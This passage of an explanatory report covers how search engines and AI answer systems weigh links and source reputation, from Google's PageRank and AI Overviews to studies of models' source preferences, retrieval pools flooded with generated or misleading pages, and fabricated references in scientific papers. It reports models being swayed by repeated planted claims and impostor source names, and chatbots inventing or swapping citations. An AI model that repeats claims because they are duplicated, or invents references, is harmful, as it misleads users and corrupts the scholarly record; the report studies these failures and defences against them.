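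A search engine first builds an index, a database of the pages it can return. In its September 2025 ruling on remedies for Google's illegal search monopoly, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) described how Google builds its index. Google extracts about a trillion links from the web, removes duplicates, and processes the remaining 100 billion or so for possible indexing. It scores pages for spam and tries to leave out those without value to users. Links lead the crawler to new pages and contribute to the quality signals that help determine how often it revisits a page.

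The second stage, candidate retrieval, finds pages that might match the question. The older method compares words. A standard formula called BM25 gives a page points for each query word it contains, with more points for rare words and an adjustment for page length. The newer method compares meanings. A program turns the query into a list of numbers *q* and each page into a list *d*, and the page's score is

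*q*₁*d*₁ + *q*₂*d*₂ + … + *q*ₙ*d*ₙ

In their plain form, both methods use only text, so a page with 500 inbound links gets the same score as an exact copy with none. But a search engine can add other signals at this stage. *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google's Pandu Nayak* reports Nayak's testimony that Google scores tens of thousands of documents on topic, PageRank, location and other signals, and keeps the top few hundred.

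Reranking then sorts the remaining pages with slower, more accurate methods. Google combines many signals at this stage, while a typical language-model reranker uses only the query and the text of each page. In a chatbot, the model then writes an answer from the top pages and chooses which to cite. Testimony in the Google case described Microsoft's Copilot as relying heavily on rankings from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, so links can influence an answer even if the model never sees them.

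| Stage | Text alone | Where links or reputation can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Index | Spam and duplicate checks on text | Finding pages, deciding how often to revisit them |
| Candidate retrieval | Matching words or meanings | Link scores in the cut to a few hundred |
| Reranking | A model that compares the query with each page | Link text, PageRank, other quality signals |
| Answer writing | Page text without source names | The source's name or address, if the model sees it |
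| Citation | How well a passage supports the answer | The source's name or address, if the model sees it |

### PageRank at Google today

PageRank still affects Google's results, but public evidence does not show how much. Google's guide to its ranking systems lists it as part of the core systems and says it has "evolved a lot" since the company's launch. The court called it a "key quality signal". Notes of two calls in which Google engineers briefed James Allan, the company's expert witness, give more detail. The U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025) describes PageRank as "a single signal relating to distance from a known good source" and an input to the quality score. The U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025) also lists it among the factors behind page quality.

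Kim called the quality score hugely important. It depends largely on the site and usually stays the same across queries. PageRank is only one of its inputs, and probably not the largest. When the plaintiffs' lawyers questioned Allan, they assumed that most of the quality signal comes from the web page itself.

Google also uses links to estimate how relevant a page is to a query. Kim named three fundamental signals that it combines for this purpose: anchors (links from other pages), body (the words on the page) and clicks (how long people stay before returning to the results). Two trial exhibits suggest that the number of links also feeds a popularity signal, along with data on visits from the Chrome browser, but the court found the evidence on popularity too limited to rely on.

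According to the notes of Nayak's call, each of Google's main signals is a weighted sum of logarithms of simpler ones:

*S* = *w*₁ log *x*₁ + *w*₂ log *x*₂ + …

If the sum uses the logarithm of the number of links, going from 10 links to 100 raises the signal as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The weights in the sum are not public.

Kim's phrase about distance from a known good source resembles TrustRank, but TrustRank adds up the trust that arrives through every link, while a pure distance measure would depend only on the shortest path. Suppose a trusted university links to a botanical society, which links to the page on pruning roses. The page is two steps from the university. A direct link from the university would bring it closer, but a thousand more links from unknown blogs would not. Under both measures, a few well-placed links would help far more than publishing more pages.

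The court describes PageRank as based on the number and importance of a page's links, which is closer to the original formula than Kim's phrase. Kim may be describing a newer version or using loose shorthand. The notes do not name the good sources or explain how Google measures distance.

Further details are inferred from internal Google documentation that leaked in 2024. Hobo Web's *What is Google Pagerank?*, a search consultant's page written with help from Gemini, counts about a dozen PageRank attributes in the leak. One is PageRank-NearestSeeds, which the consultant interprets as a score for closeness to trusted sites. A Google patent describes such a method, in which software assigns a length to each link and finds the shortest path from a set of seed pages. Together with Kim's phrase, the attribute and the patent make it plausible that Google measures distance from seeds. But an attribute's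 name does not prove that Google uses it in ranking, and companies patent many methods they never use. Kim also noted that the leaked documents name components without giving the curves and thresholds that determine their effect.

Around 2008, content farms paid students 50 cents an article and published thousands of articles on each topic. A Google signal that judged pages partly by how many others linked to them failed to keep these articles out of the results, so Google set up a page-quality team and developed new signals. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's notes, Kim said that people still complain about quality and that AI makes the problem worse.

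Gemini may benefit less from links than Google Search does. Google supplies Gemini with web pages through FastSearch, a system that retrieves fewer documents than full Search and produces lower-quality results. FastSearch relies on RankEmbed, a model that matches queries to pages by comparing lists of numbers that represent their meaning. RankEmbed works well on common queries but can do poorly on rare ones. It also uses signals other than meaning. The notes of Nayak's call don't list them, so PageRank could be one. Links could also affect RankEmbed indirectly, because Google trained it on search data from a system that already ranked pages partly by links.

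Google's competitors have to work out link authority for themselves. The court ordered Google to give qualified competitors a single copy of some index data, including each page's spam score but not its quality or popularity signals. OpenAI has been building its own index, and its executive Nick Turley testified that rare sources are especially difficult because the company may not know they exist. Links could help because a specialist's list of good sites may lead to pages that few people search for.

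### Generated pages in Google's results

Google's ranking does not keep generated pages out of the top results. *Google Doesn't Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content (331k Pages Studied)* (Law, 2026) uses data from Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools, including the AI detector used in the study. Ahrefs collected a million pages from the top ten results of 100,000 searches in June 2026 and had enough text to test about 150,000 of them.

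Of pages ranked first in search results, 8.4% appeared to be at least 80% AI-generated, compared with 11.7% of pages ranked tenth. Of pages in the top three, 5.3% appeared to be entirely AI-generated. In a separate sample with one page per domain, Google had indexed 49% of pages with little AI text and 40% of those with the most. Pages with low or moderate amounts of AI text also appeared in search results two to three times as often as pages with more.

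Law concludes that Google penalises bad content, not AI use itself. Links could explain the same pattern. Law acknowledges that sites relying heavily on AI may be newer and have less authority, but the study did not adjust for this. Visokay and colleagues found generated text more often on domains with low PageRank, so a ranking that favours well-linked sites would push generated pages down slightly even without detecting them. The post also gives no error rate for its AI detector, which further weakens the conclusion.

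### Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini compared

Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its ordinary results, often draw on different pages from those results. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 11,500 queries in December 2025. The queries included real searches, shopping questions, debate topics and requests for local services. An AI Overview appeared for 65.6% of all queries and for 51.5% of the 5,000 that best represented ordinary use.

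The researchers measured overlap for the 7,439 queries on which all three systems gave sources. For each pair of lists, they divided the number of shared pages by the total number of distinct pages across the two lists. The average overlap was 0.18 between Google results and AI Overviews, 0.16 between Google results and Gemini, and 0.11 between AI Overviews and Gemini. Each list had about nine sources, so an overlap of 0.18 means that two lists shared fewer than three.

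Low overlap does not by itself mean that AI answers ignore authority. On a sample of 100 queries, Google's ordinary results had even less in common with Bing's. What the systems chose is more informative:

| Measure | Google results | AI Overviews | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources from the 1,000 most popular sites | 37.8% | 36.5% | 27.9% |
| First-listed sources from those sites | 52.7% | 40.0% | 32.6% |
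| Overlap between two runs of the same query | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Political queries: sources with questionable credibility ratings | 10.6% | 11.4% | 15.0% |

Both AI systems were less likely than Google Search to cite popular sites and government and educational institutions. They cited Google-owned sites such as YouTube more often. The popularity ranking, Tranco, combines several lists, only one of which ranks sites by their incoming links, so these results are only indirect evidence about link authority. Credibility ratings existed for only about half of the sources on political queries.

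Access to sites explains part of the difference. Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including the BBC, Reuters and Nature, that both other systems used for at least 20 queries each. All of them block Google-Extended, the setting that lets site owners keep their pages out of Gemini's training and answers. AI Overviews can still use such sites but cited them less often than Google Search did. The preference for less popular sites remained after Grossman and colleagues accounted for blocking.

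The researchers also asked what each member of the US Congress, and each runner-up in the last election, was known for. On these questions, Gemini relied more than Google Search did on Fandom, which hosts fan-written wikis, and on Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI generates with its model Grok. A Grokipedia entry can resemble a Wikipedia article closely enough to score well in a text comparison, but it lacks the volunteer editing that made Wikipedia a useful sign of human judgment. The researchers did not check whether the Grokipedia entries were wrong.

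A false claim may need only one source to appear in an AI answer. Hours before Jake Paul boxed Anthony Joshua, an AI Overview named Paul as the winner. It cited several sources, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, contained that claim.

Gemini 2.5 Flash was a lightweight model, since superseded, and the researchers ran it without its reasoning mode. Newer systems may choose sources differently.

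### Which source a model believes

When retrieved pages disagree, the name of a source can affect which claim a model repeats. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested this with 13 open models and 7,440 pairs of conflicting statements about invented people, places and products. Because the facts and sources were fictional, the models could not rely on anything they had learned about them in training. The researchers measured

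preference = *P*(A with sources named) − *P*(A without sources)

where *P*(A) is the probability that the model gives answer A. If attributing A to a government agency and the rival answer to a social media user raises that probability from 50% to 70%, the preference for the agency is 20 points.

Overall, the models ranked government agencies first and newspapers second, ahead of named individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. All 13 favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. Most models chose an answer more than half the time even when they could reply that the question had no answer.

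Repeating a table in the prompt reversed this order. The models favoured a table that appeared twice, both times from the same social media user, over a single table from a government agency. Repetition moved the result by an average of 30 points when both copies came from one user and 34 when they came from different users. Listing both users above a single table moved it by only 6 points, so the models responded far more to repeated text than to the number of people credited with it.

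This is a serious weakness now that text takes so little effort to produce. PageRank gives extra weight to someone who publishes many pages, and a model may give extra weight to a claim it reads in several versions. Search engines remove near-duplicates, but a language model can reword a claim enough to get past simple duplicate checks. Schuster and colleagues told the models to judge the sources and ignore repetition, which reduced the effect but usually did not restore the original order. Further training of one small model, combined with a prompt about credibility, cut the effect by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preference. The tests made models choose between answers immediately, so models that reason first may be less susceptible.

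Models also show preferences among real publishers. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, showed 12 models pairs of texts with the same meaning but different source labels. Several models had strong preferences, which were similar across models. Some preferences varied sensibly by topic. Models chose the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time for health papers, but only 19% of the time for computer vision papers. Telling the models to disregard the source had little effect.

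A strong preference for a source can lead a model to choose a worse item. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 models that searched for products, hotels or academic papers. When an item that met one fewer requirement came from a favoured source and the better item came from a disfavoured one, the models chose the worse item about two-thirds of the time. They almost never did so when the sources were swapped. Relabelling an item with a favoured source made models choose it more often, while hiding the source weakened the preference. Filling in missing information about the items also helped, which suggests that models partly use a source's reputation to guess the missing details.

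A model's preference for a source is a much weaker safeguard than a link. The preference probably reflects what people have written about well-known sources, so an excellent new site doesn't benefit from it. It also depends on the source's name, which anyone can imitate. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when given its full name, but only 53% of the time when given its real handle on X. Khan and colleagues warn that impostors could exploit such confusion. An impostor can fool a model that reads only text by using a false name, but doesn't gain the links that point to the real organisation.

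### When most of the pool is generated

In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) of the search company Naver tested what happens when generated pages outnumber other pages. They collected ten web pages from Google for each of 1,000 questions with known answers. They then added one generated page per question in each of 20 rounds, until 67% of each question's pool was generated.

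The experiment had two versions. In the first, GPT-5 nano acted as a search marketing specialist and combined several of the original pages into a new article full of useful keywords. In the second, it wrote an engaging article without the originals and then replaced facts with plausible errors. BM25 or GPT-5 nano picked the top ten pages, and GPT-5 nano wrote an answer from them. The stronger GPT-5 mini judged the answers.

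| Generated share of pool | Marketing articles in top ten: BM25 | Marketing articles in top ten: model | Misleading articles in top ten: BM25 | Misleading articles in top ten: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 43% | 45% | 14% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 68% | 76% | 24% | 0.01% |
| 67% | 81% | 80% | 19% | 0.09% |

Both rankers clearly favoured the marketing articles. Had they picked at random, the generated share of the top ten would have matched the share of the pool. Answer accuracy still barely changed, going from 68.2% to 67.7% with BM25 and from 68.4% to 70.2% with the model ranker. This is not very surprising, because 67% of the marketing articles were correct by the judge's count, compared with 52% of the original pages. However, the sources became less independent, since the new articles repeated and recombined what the ten original pages already contained.

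With misleading articles, accuracy fell from 68.2% to 65.6% under BM25, even though the answers cited almost none of them. The model ranker kept nearly all of them out of its results. Its training data may already have included many of the right answers, because the questions came from MS MARCO, a public test collection researchers have used for years. It might do worse on recent events or obscure subjects. The misleading articles also lacked the keywords taken from the original pages, so a more skilful attacker could probably get more of them into BM25's results.

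Neither ranker used links, so the study does not test whether links would have limited the generated share. The original pages came from Google's results, which are ranked partly by links, but the experiment ignored that information. A ranker with a link score would probably have favoured the originals over pages nobody had linked to. It would also have penalised good new articles that had not had time to attract links.

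### When a model reads its own answers

In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) studied a narrower loop, in which a model retrieves articles based on its own earlier answers. Both work at Graphite, the search marketing firm whose counts of generated articles appeared earlier. They started with questions such as "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" and the pages that ChatGPT or AI Overviews had cited in response. A model used those pages to answer each question ten times. They then had the model expand one or more of its answers into articles, added the articles to its sources, and repeated the process.

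They counted a question about named things as collapsed when all ten answers mentioned the same ones. For other questions, such as how to improve a personal brand, every pair of answers they compared had to be a paraphrase. Of 1,528 simulations, 79.6% ended in collapse. The table gives results for questions about named things:

| How new articles entered | Model | Questions | Collapsed at start | Collapsed at end |
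|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced every source each round | GPT-5.2 Chat | 101 | 3.0% | 88.1% |
| Replaced one source each round | GPT-5.2 Chat | 101 | 3.0% | 88.1% |
| Competed with the original pages in a search | GPT-5.2 Chat | 101 | 2.0% | 77.2% |
| Competed with the original pages in a search | GPT-5.2 | 742 | 7.0% | 73.9% |

Collapse began early, with 22.8% of the questions about named things collapsing after a single article had replaced one of the original sources, compared with 28.7% when articles had replaced every source. In the Twitch example, after five rounds, every streamer appeared in either all ten answers or none. One who had appeared in half the original answers now appeared in all ten, while another who had appeared often no longer appeared at all. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro also collapsed in most simulations.

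This appears to happen because the model favours its own answers, not generated text in general. It cited articles based on its own answers 38.9% of the time, compared with 9.4% for other pages that a detector classed as generated and 7.4% for human-written ones. Those articles also answered the question more directly, which explains some of the gap. Among pages with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the rates were still 38.2% and 13.3%. Druck and Smith could not tell whether the model was responding to its own style or to an answer it would have given anyway.

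The simulations are harsher than the real web in that nobody else published anything while the loop ran. They also removed web addresses, so the model could not favour a reputable source, and the search compared only text. A collapsed answer can still be correct, but answers that all name the same streamers are poor evidence of a real consensus, because the final selection was partly random. Repeated runs of the same question settled on different streamers.

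Druck and Smith do not claim that such a loop has begun, but many of the conditions for one already exist. Their detector classed 38.9% of the pages ChatGPT cited for their questions in January 2026 as generated or partly generated, and 42.7% in June. The June share was 45.8% for questions comparing products, businesses and other named things, the questions marketers most want to influence, and 27.5% for the rest. These figures do not show how many of the pages began as ChatGPT's own answers. A detector would also miss an article that a person wrote from a list ChatGPT supplied, although the article would feed the same answer back to the model.

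## Citation graphs in science

Scholars recorded which works they relied on long before the web existed, and the inventors of PageRank drew on the study of those citations. Like a hyperlink, a citation points from one document to another, but it is slower to make and much harder to undo. It carries the date of the citing paper and nearly always points to earlier work, so two papers can seldom cite each other. This rules out the most efficient kind of link farm, in which a target and its boosting pages link back and forth. Editors and reviewers see the reference list before publication, although they may not check it. A blogger can delete a link in seconds, but a published reference list changes only if the journal issues a correction.

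Citations also count towards jobs, promotions and grants. This gives scholars a reason to do work that others will cite, but it weakens one of the main reasons for trusting a link, which is that the linker gains nothing if the page does well. Scholars both make citations and gain from them, and they can cite themselves and their friends, trade citations or buy them.

### From citation counts to embeddings

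Scholarly search engines use citations to rank results. Google Scholar, for example, ranks papers by how often and how recently others have cited them, as well as by their text, author and place of publication. Citations take months or years to arrive, so citation counts are little help in judging a new paper.

SPECTER, a program from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, avoids the wait by using citations only during training. Cohan, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *SPECTER*, started from a language model that had learned from scientific text. They trained it to turn a paper's title and abstract into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that related papers get similar lists. Each training example consists of a query paper *Q*, a paper *P* that *Q* cites, and a paper *N* that *Q* does not cite. Training tries to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

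*L* = max(*d*(*Q*, *P*) − *d*(*Q*, *N*) + *m*, 0)

Here *d* is the straight-line distance between two embeddings, and *m* is a margin, which Cohan and colleagues set to 1. If the cited paper is at a distance of 2.0 from the query and the uncited one is at 2.4, the loss is 0.6, so training pulls the cited paper closer and pushes the uncited one away. Once the uncited paper is at least 1 unit farther from the query than the cited one, the loss is zero and the example has no further effect.

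Papers drawn at random make easy examples, because a study of rose genetics differs obviously from one of bridge design. In two of every five examples, Cohan and colleagues therefore used a harder paper, which the query paper does not cite but one of its references does. In all, they built about 684,000 examples from 146,000 query papers.

SPECTER, a language model trained on citations, averaged 80.0 points on a benchmark of seven tasks, such as sorting papers by topic and predicting which papers people view together. The same model without the citation training averaged 59.6. In a live test on a list of similar papers, readers' clickthrough rate was 46.5% higher with SPECTER than with a ranking by textual similarity. Adding authors' names to the input lowered the benchmark average to 67.3, so the final version leaves them out. An author's fame therefore cannot directly affect how the model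 represents a new paper.

About 70% of the training data for the first version of SPECTER came from computer science and biomedicine. Its successor, SPECTER2, was trained on six million examples in 23 fields, according to *Citation Recommendation using Deep Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2025).

Like LinkBERT, SPECTER learns which documents are related but does not learn how good they are. A citation pulls two papers' embeddings together just as strongly when it refutes the cited paper as when it praises it. A missing citation is also weak evidence that two papers are unrelated, since authors overlook relevant work or run out of space. *Neighborhood Contrastive Learning for Scientific Document Representations with Citation Embeddings* (2022) criticises SPECTER's choice of training examples and instead picks both similar and dissimilar papers from the query paper's neighbourhood in an embedding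 space built from citations.

AI research assistants typically use retrieval-augmented generation on a database of papers, and can choose sources using both embeddings and citation counts. Fraudulent papers in the database can mislead the assistant. A language model that writes references from memory can also cite papers that don't exist.

### Papers and citations for sale

Paper mills are businesses that mass-produce low-quality or fabricated papers and sell them to people who need publications. In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*, Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) gathered 32,786 suspected mill papers from lists that experts had compiled. The number of such papers was doubling every 1.5 years, compared with every 15 years for all scientific publications. At those rates, mill papers would increase 16-fold in six years, while all papers would increase by about 30%. The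 researchers acknowledge that better detection may account for some of the growth, although experts believe that most mill papers remain undetected.

Peer review is much of the reason to trust a citation more than a hyperlink, but some editors appear to have helped fraudulent papers pass it. The journal *PLOS ONE* names the editor who handled each paper, so Richardson and colleagues could test which editors had accepted problem papers more often than chance would explain. They flagged 45 of 18,329 editors. Those editors handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30.2% of those it later retracted, a retraction rate about 33 times that of the other editors. The ratio is somewhat inflated because retractions were one of the grounds for flagging an editor. But 25 of the 45 had also written papers that the journal retracted, which is harder to explain by chance.

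Richardson and colleagues counted only papers, but each paper's references also add citations to the graph. A paper mill that publishes 1,000 papers with 40 references each adds 40,000 citations, any of which can be to a paying customer's work.

Some sellers offer citations directly. In *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched about 1.6 million Google Scholar profiles for signs of citation fraud and came across a service that boosts citation counts. They bought 50 citations from it under the name of an invented author. This one purchase shows that citations can be bought for a fictional author, but not how common the practice is. Their survey of faculty at highly ranked universities also confirmed that evaluators widely use Google Scholar to judge scientists.

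Google Scholar's citation counts have long been open to manipulation. For *The Google Scholar Experiment* (2013), Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas put false papers online. Once Google Scholar indexed them, the citation counts of the researchers cited in them rose sharply. In 2024, Haider and colleagues found that Google Scholar listed papers containing stock chatbot phrases alongside ordinary research.

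Invented authors have since appeared in academic records, as invented papers had before. *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* (Maiberg, 2026) describes records credited to researchers with names like Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. A preliminary study counted 1,655 records with apparently fictitious authors, according to La Nación's *Un estudio detectó autores “fantasmas” de IA en publicaciones académicas* (2026).

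### References to works that do not exist

A reference that a language model invents can look normal. In an experiment on mental-health research, GPT-4o wrote six literature reviews with 176 references, nearly 20% of which were to works that do not exist. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a *Nature* investigation (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), examines one of these invented references. The reference lists a real researcher in the field as first author and co-authors who have published with that researcher, and its volume and page numbers are plausible. Its DOI, the permanent identifier of a publication, begins like others from the same journal but does not resolve.

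Several teams have counted references to invented works in published papers. A program typically searches scholarly databases for each reference and flags it if nothing matches. People or a second program then have to separate invented works from typing errors, obscure sources and gaps in the databases.

In *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe examined every paper from three series of language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 papers cited at least one work that does not exist, and half of them came from the most recent conference. The detection company GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers accepted to NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and its staff checked every flag. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that they found 100 fabricated references in 53 papers, and that three to five expert reviewers had read each of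 those papers.

Manual checking can greatly reduce the count of suspected fake references. In a study of computing-education papers, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) started with 464 suspicious references and confirmed 30 as fake, in 14 papers. The standard was deliberately conservative, so some of the other 434 may also be fake. At the field's SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the confirmed number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

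Maxim Topaz and colleagues published an audit of journal references in *The Lancet* in May 2026. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports that it covered about 2.5 million open-access papers, published between January 2023 and mid-February 2026, from PubMed Central, a US archive of biomedical articles. The team counted a reference as fabricated if its title did not appear in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex or Google Scholar. The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* (2026) reports that the team found 4,046 fabricated references and the rate rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026.

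Naddaf and Quill took a random sample of more than 4,000 publications from five large publishers. The company Grounded AI ranked them by how suspicious their references looked, and *Nature*'s journalists checked the worst 100 by hand. At least 65 cited something that did not seem to exist. If that share of the full sample held across the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 would have invalid references.

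| Documents | Counted by | Papers with at least one fake reference |
|---|---|---|
| Three language-technology conference series, 2025 | Sakai and colleagues | 2.6% |
| Five large publishers, 2025 | Naddaf and Quill | At least 1.6% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | GPTZero | 1.1% |
| Open-access papers in PubMed Central, early 2026 | Topaz and colleagues | 0.36% |

The largest count of fake references estimates their total without deciding which individual ones are fake. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 111 million references from PubMed Central and three preprint servers, which host papers not yet peer reviewed. They matched 95.1% of the references by title in two databases. After they removed non-academic sources and corrected badly extracted titles, 1.54% remained unmatched, and a Google Scholar search reduced that further. Some references had failed to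 match before chatbots existed, so the researchers treated that earlier rate as ordinary error and counted only the excess.

By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv (biology), 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science) and 1.91% on SSRN (social sciences and law). The total for 2025 comes to 146,932, if the trend held until December.

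The *Lancet* audit of PubMed Central by Topaz and colleagues checked about 39 references per paper, so its figure for early 2026 works out at about 1.5 fakes per 10,000 references. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central several months earlier was 27 per 10,000. The most likely reason for the gap is that the *Lancet* audit excluded references without PubMed identifiers, a limitation that Practical Neurology (2026) mentions. This removed over a fifth of all references and possibly most of the fakes, since an invented paper has no identifier of its own. The audit's validation also did not estimate how many fakes it missed. Zhao and colleagues may have overestimated the rate if authors now cite more genuine works that the databases don't cover, but that would hardly explain an 18-fold difference.

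Most affected papers contain only a few fake references. In the *Lancet* audit, 91% had one or two, although one cancer paper had 18 among its 30 references. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that the growth was mostly in papers where under a tenth of the references failed to match. Removing only the worst papers would therefore leave most of the problem.

Language models are very probably the main cause of the rise. It began after their adoption, and in Zhao and colleagues' data it was larger in arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44). Neither audit proves that language models caused it, and Topaz also blames paper mills and weak review. Even specialists can miss a fake reference. In an interview with 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, Topaz described using a chatbot to polish a commentary and then checking the references, but the journal's editor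 still found one that the chatbot had made up.

### Testing the defences

Checking references against databases takes the least work of any defence, but people still have to review the results. Of the 100 publications that Grounded AI's tool ranked as most suspicious, 22 had only genuine references and 13 remained unclear. The tool was right in 65% to 78% of the cases where it should have been most reliable. GPTZero screened over 700,000 references in submissions to ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference, and passed 9,000 to people for checking. The flagged references came from about 1,000 manuscripts, and the organisers rejected any manuscript found to contain a fabricated reference.

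Naddaf and Quill report signs that screening works. Grounded AI flags about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published papers. An editor of the *Review of International Political Economy* rejected a quarter of some 100 submissions in January over fake references. But Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained. This may be because screening leads journals to reject many bad manuscripts, but they leave the reference lists of those they accept largely unchecked.

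A title search also misses some fake references. *Testing Our Foundations* gives an example that has a real title and the right venue but lists prominent researchers who did not write the paper. More seriously, fakes are getting into the databases used for checking. Google Scholar creates entries for works it knows only from other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries with no real publication behind them. Their method accepted a reference if several papers had cited the same title, so a fake that enough authors copied would pass. Requiring the document itself, not just a record of it, would close this gap.

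Web of Science and Scopus, two databases that assess journals before admitting them, can delist an entire journal if its standards slip. Their lists of admitted journals serve a similar purpose to TrustRank's seed set. Richardson and colleagues examined delisting among the journals used by ARDA, a business that guarantees its customers publication. Of 39 Scopus journals that ARDA advertised in 2020, Scopus later dropped 13, or 33%, compared with 0.5% of all its active journals. Scopus evidently targeted the right journals, but ARDA took a group of the dropped journals off its website and added new ones. Its list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. Each database delists around a hundred journals a year, about a tenth of the number that publish papers from paper mills.

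Retractions come late, if at all. Richardson and colleagues identified 2,213 papers that shared images with other papers in a way that suggests fraud, and journals had retracted only 34.1% of them. In the *Lancet* audit, publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the papers with fabricated references. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes a dispute over what publishers should do about such papers. Two former medical editors, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, want them all retracted because authors are responsible for everything in their papers. Topaz and the ethicist David Resnik would retract only papers whose fake references matter to the conclusions.

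Retraction data may be more useful in bulk than paper by paper for computing scores from the graph. In the *PLOS ONE* analysis, a few hundred retractions and some public complaints were enough to identify 45 editors, who had also handled thousands of unretracted articles.

Preprint servers have fewer checks to begin with. In late 2025, arXiv's computer-science section began requiring review articles and position papers to pass peer review before submission. It did this because of the volume of generated submissions, but it also makes sense to be strict about references in reviews. In the *Lancet* audit, review articles had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other types, and medical guidelines draw on reviews.

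In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the computer-science section, argued that such evidence makes everything else in the paper untrustworthy (statement reprinted in FlowingData, 2026). After the ban, authors can ask to return, but arXiv may first ask for work that has passed peer review elsewhere (CERN Courier, 2026). All co-authors who agreed to the submission normally share responsibility.

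The penalty is severe enough to make people check their references, provided arXiv finds the offenders. Before the ban, arXiv's moderators rejected manuscripts with fabricated references more often than others, but Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of such references still got through. arXiv now uses a detection program and accepts complaints from readers. Research-integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) support the ban but doubt that anyone can enforce it at scale. Zhao and colleagues' data stop in August 2025, so they provide a baseline for judging the ban but can't show whether it works.

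### Whether a real paper deserved its citation

All these checks establish at most that a cited work exists, not that it deserved the citation. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* retracted a commentary on the ageing brain in July 2026 because most of its dozen or so references could not be found. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) reports the authors' explanation that they had asked Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed identifiers into formatted references. If so, they had judged real papers worth citing, but Copilot replaced most of those references with ones that could not be found. Conversely, an author may cite a real paper without reading it because a chatbot suggested it, and that reference passes a database check although nobody judged the paper worth citing.

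Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate or biased references to real works are a bigger problem than invented ones, and that nobody can yet detect them reliably. According to *Who Gets Cited?* (2025), Algaba and colleagues found that language models asked for reference lists strongly favour papers that already have many citations, along with recent papers, short titles and prestigious journals and conferences.

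Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, compared six models with human authors. They removed over 63,000 citing passages from 1,746 language-technology papers and had each model write a replacement with its own citations. The models cited popular papers more than the human authors had. The gap was widest in citations that drew a contrast with other work, where people more often cite recent, little-known papers. The models also favoured older papers, which conflicts with the earlier result, so the preference for highly cited papers is much better established than any preference for older or newer ones.

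The models' citations were also significantly less critical. A critical citation is better evidence that its author has read the work closely than an approving one from a model, though having fewer of them might make citation counts a cleaner measure of approval, since a count treats praise and criticism alike. The models did better than people at citing researchers outside their immediate network of co-authors. Human authors often cited researchers close to them in that network, especially for support.

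Published papers show the same tilt towards prominent scientists. Zhao and colleagues found that real scientists named in fabricated references had on average 58.3% more citations than those named in comparable genuine references. In papers containing fabricated references, the genuine references also leaned towards prominent authors, which suggests that models had picked some of them too. Another explanation is that people who cite fabricated works tend to be inexperienced, and newcomers may favour famous names whether or not they use a chatbot.

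A small preference for well-known papers can grow because each new bibliography becomes part of the citation graph. Suppose the best-known tenth of a field's papers holds half of all its citations and gets half of the new ones that human authors choose. If models choose 30% of all new references and give two-thirds of them to the same papers, those papers' share of new citations rises to 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 66.7% = 55%. Search engines then rank those papers higher, and later models are trained on text that cites them more often. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how many references models now choose, but the experiments imply that the share would rise.

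One proposed defence against fabricated references is to ask several models and keep only the references they agree on, but this could worsen the bias toward famous papers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked 69,557 references from ten models and found that accuracy rose from 16.5% to 95.6% when three or more models agreed on a reference. The filter is therefore very effective at excluding papers that do not exist. However, models are most likely to agree on famous papers, so it would probably also discard many good papers that few people have cited.

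## Faking, buying and inheriting hyperlinks

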